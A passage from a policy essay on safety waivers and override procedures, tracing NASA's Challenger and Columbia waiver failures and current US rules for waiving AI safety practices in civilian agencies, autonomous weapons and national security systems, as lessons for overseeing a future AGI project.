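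NASA's paperwork continued to understate the danger. Most problem reports still listed the joint as 1R, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident. In the month Weeks signed the waiver, NASA also stopped requiring project offices such as Marshall's to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston.

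### Six waivers in six months

Hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, though nobody had expected gas to reach the rings. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. Because of this margin of about 5 per cent, Marshall recorded that the damage was no reason to hold up launches.

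In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster nozzle joint with two O-rings that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest predicted maximum of 0.070. The gas had also eroded the second ring. In July, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint, which meant that no shuttle could fly until somebody had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for each of the next six flights.

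| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | 81°F | Heat reached a ring in one nozzle joint |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | 76°F | Erosion in one nozzle joint |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | 79°F | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | 75°F | Erosion in one nozzle joint; gas passed the first ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | 76°F | Erosion in both nozzle joints |
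| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | 58°F | Damage in both nozzle joints and one field joint |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | 31°F | A field joint failed |

Three officials who had to approve Challenger's launch knew nothing about the constraint or the six waivers, according to the Rogers Commission. They were Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, but it had not done so. However, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed officials at headquarters in August 1985 on the whole history of O-ring damage and advised them that it was safe to keep flying.

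The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint too. He said he had not really thought about it, but only the nozzle joint had shown erosion of a second ring. Ride pointed out that if the predictions had failed for one joint, similar predictions for the other were also suspect. Somebody outside Marshall might have made the same point in July 1985 if Marshall had reported the constraint.

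Challenger's final launch had no recorded waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, while the engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission that he wrote it "because I was asked to do it". He understood that Marshall's engineering director wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. This in effect gave the launch constraint an expiry date, which the 1983 waiver did not have. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem closed, and the constraint did not come up in the final reviews. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake.

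These waivers can't be used to estimate the rate of habituation in the cost model, because Mulloy waived the constraint every time and the first waiver seems to have been as easy as the sixth. He had no superior to persuade, no waiting period and no duty to publish anything, so the political cost C and the delay cost D were both close to zero from the start. The record is strong evidence that a safety check is worthless if the official responsible for it can waive it at will, but weaker evidence that repetition makes an override easier when it is difficult at first.

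### The signed fax

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned how cold the next morning would be. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged this, and two Thiokol participants recalled that George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them asked the vice-president for engineering to put on his "management hat", and four managers then made the final decision without the engineers who had objected. They returned to the call and recommended launching.

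Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed it and faxed it just before midnight. Early the next morning Mulloy showed the fax to William Lucas, Marshall's director. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed the launch. He later testified that he did not tell Moore or Aldrich about this because he had seen a signed document indicating that the temperature would not matter.

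The signature therefore reassured the next person who read it. Dyzenhaus fears a similar effect in law, where a weak procedure can hide the lack of any real constraint. An override clause could reduce this danger by requiring that the board's refusal and the names of those who objected stay attached to the president's signed reasons.

The prospect of blame did not stop the Challenger launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued for a delay and said he would not want to explain a launch to a board of inquiry. Others told him the decision was not his concern. After the seven crew members died, memos, forms and a fax helped the Rogers Commission establish who had objected, who had changed position and who had signed.

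### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined these records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She at first suspected misconduct but found that Mulloy's waivers followed NASA's procedures. She called the process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers and managers saw a result that the design did not predict, justified it as an acceptable risk, and then judged the next result against this new standard. In her account, schedule pressure influenced what they considered reasonable, but no one decided to trade safety for speed.

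Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". Each time a shuttle flew with O-ring erosion and nothing happened, managers concluded that the risk was lower than they had thought.

Normalization of deviance differs from habituation in the cost model because it lowers the estimate of the danger rather than the cost of an override. In the earlier example, if a few safe training runs cut the president's estimate of the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 5, the step's value would rise from 8 to 47, enough to outweigh an unchanged override cost of 20. Making each override harder than the last would help only if the cost rose faster than the president's confidence.

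A safe flight is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a manager thinks a joint is equally likely to fail once in 100 flights or once in ten. Six safe flights should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that the rate is one in ten from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent. But five of the six flights in 1985 and 1986 came back with damage, which should have raised that estimate.

The six flights were also a poor guide to a launch at 31°F. The night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

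### Whether the managers knew

The rival account is that managers understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, says the Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Testimony that NASA approved the 1983 waiver to let a flight go ahead supports the rival account, as does the Commission's conclusion that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis warned that cold made leaks more likely, but the one-page version for headquarters did not mention temperature.

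Other evidence fits Vaughan's account better. Managers kept describing the backup ring as reliable in internal reports, where they had little reason to deceive anyone. Mulloy helped impose the constraint, which would be odd for someone trying to hide the problem. Managers had also postponed Challenger's launch by a day because of high winds, so they were willing to delay a launch for a danger they believed in.

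The best way to tell the accounts apart would be to compare what managers wrote privately with what they told the reviews. People who were knowingly gambling should sound more worried in private, whereas people who had come to see the risk as normal should sound the same in both. The strongest private warnings came from Thiokol's engineers. Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and Robert Ebeling opened a report that October with the word "HELP!", but neither had the power to sign a waiver.

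Vaughan's account probably explains the years of growing tolerance better, while the rival account fits at least part of the night before the launch, when Thiokol's managers set aside a specific warning under pressure from their customer. The difference matters for an override clause because the threat of blame can deter an official who knows that a step is a gamble, but has little effect on one who sincerely thinks it is safe. An official who thinks so needs to hear from somebody who has not grown used to the problem.

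### The backlog before Columbia

Columbia's accident began when insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had come to treat the strikes as normal. After foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers justified the next launch by repeating earlier assessments. The official who led the management team during Columbia's flight admitted in an email that this reasoning was "lousy".

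Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Hastings-Woodhouse would place the opposite burden of proof on an AGI project, requiring it to show that it is safe.

The Columbia investigators counted 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had accepted the danger by granting waivers for 3,233 of them (77 per cent). More than 36 per cent of these waivers, over 1,160, had not been reviewed since 1993 or earlier. Only expert users could search the waiver database effectively.

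NASA was warned repeatedly before the Columbia accident. After Challenger, the National Research Council audited how the agency assessed risks and reported in 1988 that waiver decisions were subjective and that their written justifications seemed biased towards showing that a design was safe. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) warned that past success did not rule out serious problems.

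The Rogers Commission had also recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not given it that authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. By 2003, one safety official in Houston held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

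The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The aviation journalist Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". Under this arrangement, the official who needs a waiver to meet a deadline would not be the one who grants it. However, NASA only had to plan the authority in detail, not set it up, before shuttles could fly again.

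### Too many waivers, no expiry and the wrong signature

NASA first reduced the number of waivers. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that a two-year review cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. The original total was larger than the investigators' 3,233 because it included waivers of less critical requirements. Many of the discarded waivers concerned parts that no longer flew or that engineers had since redesigned, and some were duplicates. They had inflated the apparent number of risks NASA was taking and made the real ones hard to find.

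A purge of waivers does not last if new ones can stay open indefinitely. NASA purged its waivers after Challenger, and Kelly notes that most of those on file in 2003 had been there since then. An expiry date would have removed the obsolete waivers automatically and forced someone to justify keeping the rest.

An expiry date isn't enough if the person who issued a waiver can also renew it. Mulloy's waivers of the 1985 constraint each lasted for only one flight, and he issued a new one every time. The 1983 waiver lasted longer, and the headquarters official who signed it was senior enough, but he thought the boosters were among the safest parts of the shuttle and nobody had to ask him again. A better rule would have required a senior official outside the booster project to approve each renewal after reading the latest damage reports.

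NASA came closer to this in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's flight that July. Its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching because foam could break away from 37 brackets on the fuel tank. They wrote their dissent by hand on the certificate of flight readiness (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). According to Spaceflight Now, Discovery's was the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

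NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled O'Connor and Scolese and explained his reasons publicly. *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* quotes him as saying that he did not see the foam as "a crew loss situation", because astronauts in a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) agreed that the crew could return safely, but they still wanted NASA to redesign the brackets first. Spaceflight Now reported that Griffin said he would move to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle.

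Griffin's decision to launch Discovery over objections was a far better override than any of Mulloy's. Griffin was the head of the agency, the objectors' names and reasons were public, and everyone agreed on what the danger was. Discovery returned safely, but that does not settle whether he was right.

But Griffin was already committed when the objection came, as Douglas Hurd was over the Pergau dam. SpaceNews reports that Griffin had announced in April, two months before the vote, that the brackets would fly unchanged. The dissent also caused him little trouble because both men accepted his decision. At a later review, according to SpaceRef, the safety and engineering offices again voted against flying without objecting to the launch. Two such votes are too few to show a habit, but officials could easily get used to voting no-go while consenting to the launch.

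NASA's current rules separate judgements of technical risk from schedule management. A programme manager can no longer waive a technical requirement without the agreement of a technical authority for engineering, safety or crew health, who works outside the programme's chain of command. If they can't agree, the dispute can go up to the administrator, who can overrule either of them.

A crewed flight in 2024 suggests that refusals can hold under this system. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station that June, and several of its thrusters failed on the approach. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA was not confident enough in the thrusters and brought it back empty. But refusing was easier than in 1986, because the astronauts could wait on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule.

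## AI safety rules that officials can already waive

American officials can already waive some AI safety rules, but the record is short. The main rule for civilian agencies took full effect only in April 2026, and the Defense Department has disclosed almost nothing about its own waivers. These rules are the closest existing cases to an AI safety veto that a president can override, because they concern AI itself. But they are a weaker test of overrides than ministerial directions, because no independent board holds a veto and the rules mostly allow waivers, which officials grant before anyone has refused anything.

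### Waivers in civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies, set the current civilian rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Examples include identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and running safety-critical infrastructure.

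Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, keep people in charge of it, collect feedback and let those affected appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI.

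An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power to subordinates, must recertify every waiver each year, and must send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary of each waiver or states that it has none.

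These terms are much stricter than those of NASA's 1983 waiver, which apparently covered 20 launches without a renewal. But the chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, is also responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency, and so may want the system to go ahead. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle's boosters, had a similar conflict when he waived his own launch constraint. OMB, which reads the waivers, told agencies in the same memo to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", so a chief AI officer who waived a slow review would have little reason to expect a reprimand.

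The American rules on secrecy are better than Britain's in one respect. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency that keeps systems out of its public inventory to publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements were waived for each. The British government refuses to give even a count of its confidential directions. The guidance also forbids agencies from withholding a system from the inventory to prevent embarrassment. However, the intelligence agencies don't have to report waivers at all.

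### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The answers varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to development |
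| Labor | Reported pausing or ending every system that did not comply; listed one high-impact system |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact system; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet every requirement |
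| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

Most agencies did not mention waivers. FedScoop describes the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, and reported the waiver to OMB. The sentence FedScoop quotes from the inventory gives no reason for the waiver.

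The Los Alamos waiver, the best documented under these rules, may have set aside a requirement that did not apply. The department does not classify the tool as high-impact, so the review was not compulsory. The memo's definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as Los Alamos, although the memo does cover AI used on an agency's behalf.

The Department of Energy relabelled two systems, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. But it exempted the systems from all the required practices, whereas a waiver would have exempted them only from the practices it named. The department made the change just as the deadline arrived.

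### Why there were so few waivers

It is easier for an agency to decide that a system is not high-impact than to get a waiver for it. M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an "appropriate agency official" can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition. The official has to write down the decision and notify the chief AI officer, who can reverse it. The agency gives OMB the paperwork only if OMB asks, and nobody has to renew the decision each year. Agencies must publish a summary, as they do for waivers.

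The cost model predicted this weakness, in which officials reclassify a system when that is easier than an override. Agencies reclassified systems far more often than they used waivers. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI and classed 12 per cent of them, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They set aside the presumption that another 110 were high-impact, which is about one such decision for every four systems that kept the label.

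Many agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, which is easier to judge. Similarly, if the board of an AGI project reviewed only "major" training runs, people would argue about what counts as major. There would be less to argue about if it reviewed every run above a set amount of computing power.

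Agencies could also avoid asking for a waiver by calling a system a pilot, which exempts it if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, or by missing the deadline. NASA, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency all listed high-impact systems that did not fully comply, and five departments had published no update. FedScoop reported no penalty for any of them, and officials have little reason to sign a waiver if they can ignore the requirement without penalty.

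The low number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that the rule deterred anyone. Some agencies probably did comply. The best sign is the 90 entries from Veterans Affairs, though a completed form does not prove that the testing was good. The low number of waivers is also poor evidence against habituation, because agencies had barely begun to use the procedure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

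Agencies do not have to publish how many waiver requests their chief AI officers turned down, but that number would make the record easier to interpret. So would an outside review of the 110 systems that were reclassified as not high-impact. If the reviewer agreed with nearly all of the reclassifications, the low number of waivers would look much more like compliance.

### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

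The Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has more in common with the safety gates proposed for an AGI project. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research at the first gate and the head of acquisition at the second.

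The reviewers have to verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must also stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot keep within its intended time and area. Before the weapon enters service, the reviewers need results from tests in realistic conditions. The department may not go ahead without their approval.

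In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who serve as reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need, require written reasons or set an expiry date for waivers. It also lets the deputy secretary grant a waiver before the reviewers have looked at the weapon. Investigators could read the reviewers' objections after an override, but a waiver granted that early might leave them no findings to read.

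Many weapons are exempt from the review, including some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The department first issued the directive in 2012. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, an official said that the department had started the process under the new version, but did not say what it was reviewing.

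More than six years without a review could mean that nobody was building the weapons the directive was meant to catch, or that the exemptions covered them. As with the civilian waivers, it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

Congress has added reporting duties through its annual defence bills. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces them from the bill for fiscal year 2024, which required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year's bill required yearly reports until the end of 2029 on autonomous weapons the department approves or deploys, including those with waivers. The bill for 2026 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (U.S. Congress, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

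This fills some of the gaps in the directive, since somebody now has to write down a reason and an end date. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. But the notice may arrive a month after the waiver, when the weapon could already be in use. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the secretary need not tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and that an open-ended waiver could continue for years without appearing in a later report. They recommend requiring updates in both cases.

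The notification law covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the department cannot end its duty to notify Congress by renaming the directive. But if a new version required fewer reviews, officials would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices. The committees would learn of the change from the briefing that the 2024 bill requires, but Congress would have to pass a law to reverse it.

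The House and Senate were both considering such laws for fiscal year 2027. The House version is almost purely an attribution requirement: it would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version sets out a much more detailed policy but does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

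### A preference for speed

A waiver is less politically risky for an official whose superiors have already said they prefer speed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that said the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). An under secretary who requested a waiver after reading that could reasonably claim to be carrying out policy. In the cost model, the strategy lowers the political cost C of every waiver before anyone has asked for one.

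The strategy also affected limits set by suppliers, because it called for AI companies to let the department put their models to "any lawful use" (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The dispute went to federal court.

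Anthropic's limits worked like a hard stop because nobody in the chain of command could set them aside without changing the contract. The government responded by trying to remove the supplier. This fits the prediction that officials will try to abolish a hard stop that blocks something they badly want. But a company is easier to replace than a board created by statute, and many federal agencies continued to use Claude in some form.

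### The safeguards that a president withdrew

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, such as those that the military and intelligence agencies use for their missions. Under President Biden, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set rules for these systems. It banned some uses outright, such as removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight.

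Chief AI officers could waive these practices but not the bans, which covered a few extreme cases. The framework's waiver terms were the most careful of the three sets. The officer had to consult civil liberties officials or other relevant staff, tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and reconsider the waiver within a year. Departments had to publish a yearly count of all their waivers and of those still active.

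The framework lasted just over 19 months. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, because officials wrote it to carry out the memorandum. The president could therefore withdraw the whole framework without overriding its bans or granting any waivers.

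| | Civilian AI (M-25-21) | Autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | National security AI (2024 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may waive | Agency's chief AI officer | Deputy secretary of defense | Agency's chief AI officer |
| Grounds | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Urgent military need | The same as for civilian AI, or exceptionally grave damage to national security |
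| Time limit | None, but yearly certification | None | One year, renewable |
| Who is told | OMB, within 30 days | Defence committees of Congress, within 30 days | Department head and national security adviser, within three days |
| What the public sees | A summary of each waiver | No required publication | A yearly count |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | 2023 text is the latest public version; update was due in September | Rescinded in June 2026 |

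The June memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. That policy is supposed to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The Defense Department had the same deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts it in early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The duty to report weapon waivers to Congress remains in force because, unlike the withdrawn safeguards, it is in a statute.

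Klare reads the June memorandum as a move towards caution, and parts of it support that reading. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, requires testing, and forbids unlawful surveillance. But it leaves later policies to set the terms on which officials may skip the tests, and it calls for a classified annex.

The memorandum contains one detailed waiver procedure, which concerns suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A president could likewise require every exception to a safety test to have an expiry date and a named signatory.

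### Research that the rules do not reach

An AGI project could avoid most of these rules without a waiver. M-25-21 exempts basic and applied research unless it aims to develop a particular application for an agency to use. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and excludes cyber capabilities. A training run for a general-purpose model in a classified laboratory might therefore fall outside both.

The 2026 defence bill also requires the Defense Department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. But Basumallik and colleagues explain that the department has to assess only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users in the department, and not those it uses solely for research and development. They warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would vote before a new model had any users, even inside the project.

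The timetable is also slow. The department has until June 2027 to finish the assessment method and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. Another provision called for a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AGI, including its governance and technical safeguards, with a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed. The department may have created it without announcing it, since Congress had not required an announcement.

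### Who reads a classified explanation

If a president overrode the board of a secret AGI project, few people could read the reasons. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks identifies several audiences for explanations that never leave the executive branch: the officials who carry out the decision, future administrations, foreign allies, and an imagined public that would judge the reasoning if it came out. Deeks concludes that secret reasons offer a "modest yet achievable" check and can improve decisions.

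These readers differ in how much they could punish a president for a poor explanation. Officials who have to carry out the override could resign, or refuse if they thought it unlawful, which would be a real setback for the president as long as the project depended on them. Allies could withhold intelligence or chips, but only if the president had told them about the override.

A future administration could open the file, reverse the policy and publish the reasons, but by then the president would be out of office and the project might have trained several more models. Imagining the public's reaction would influence a president only if they feared a leak. That fear could be strong in a project with thousands of staff, but a president who expected to win the race before anything leaked might disregard the risk.

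Government officials who read waivers are the weakest check when they answer to the person whose reasons they are reading. The national security adviser, who received the waivers under the 2024 framework, and the director of OMB, who receives the civilian ones, both work for the president. They can restrain a department that the White House thinks is reckless, but they can do very little if the White House wants the department to go faster.

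Congress is the main outside reader of waiver notices, but it needs to be able to ask questions. In August 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, limited Congress to written information. Lawfare, a website on national security law, objected that this prevented the committees from compelling further explanation. The law on weapon waivers also requires only a written notice. An override clause could instead require someone who knows the evidence to answer the committee's questions in person before the work restarts.

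Deeks notes that public reasons can improve decisions, deter abuses and keep officials closer to legal standards. The argument about better decisions may matter more than the one about punishment. Secrecy removes much of the deterrence, but a competent reader can still catch a mistake in a written explanation if they see it in time. For an AI safety veto, the best reader would be the board, which already has clearance and knows the technical evidence. It could point out that the president's reasons relied on a test that the project had never run.

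### The government's own AI testers

A safety board would need technical staff to tell it when a model was dangerous. The Commerce Department has a small group that does such work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests new AI models but cannot stop a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The White House gained influence over the center during 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to The Information. The same report, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

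In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

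Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but the evidence so far shows a change in who supervises the staff, and neither report describes anyone in the White House changing a finding.

The arrangement would still be risky for a safety veto because it could change the evidence before the board decides whether to veto a step. If testers report informally to the president's staff, an adviser can learn of a bad result early and ask for another test, a softer summary or a narrower conclusion. The board might then approve the step in good faith, and the president would have nothing to override. The record would show that the board and the president agreed, but it would not include the first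 result.

An informal reporting line is also hard to oversee. When the Energy Department denied the nuclear safety board access to documents, the board could list the denials for Congress. A phone call between a tester and a White House aide leaves no such record. A statute could give the board its own testers and require them to file each result with the board before discussing it with anyone else.

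Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Cairncross would also help run a White House working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. An official in that position has reasons to want the accord to look successful, and the center's tests are one way to find out whether it is.

### Company release gates

AI companies have their own safety gates, and their leaders can usually overrule the staff who run them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for example, an internal group of experts makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The expert group's role is much closer to giving advice than to holding a veto that leaders can override.

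Company safety reviews can also fail without anyone overriding them. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that drew some answers from an early form of GPT-4, without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had, and said that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

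Nobody had to sign anything to start that test, so no one stated the reasons for it or accepted the risk by name. The public learned of it more than a year later, from someone who had left the company. A rule requiring an override would not have helped unless something also stopped the test from running without one. Strom's hospital software provided that kind of block.
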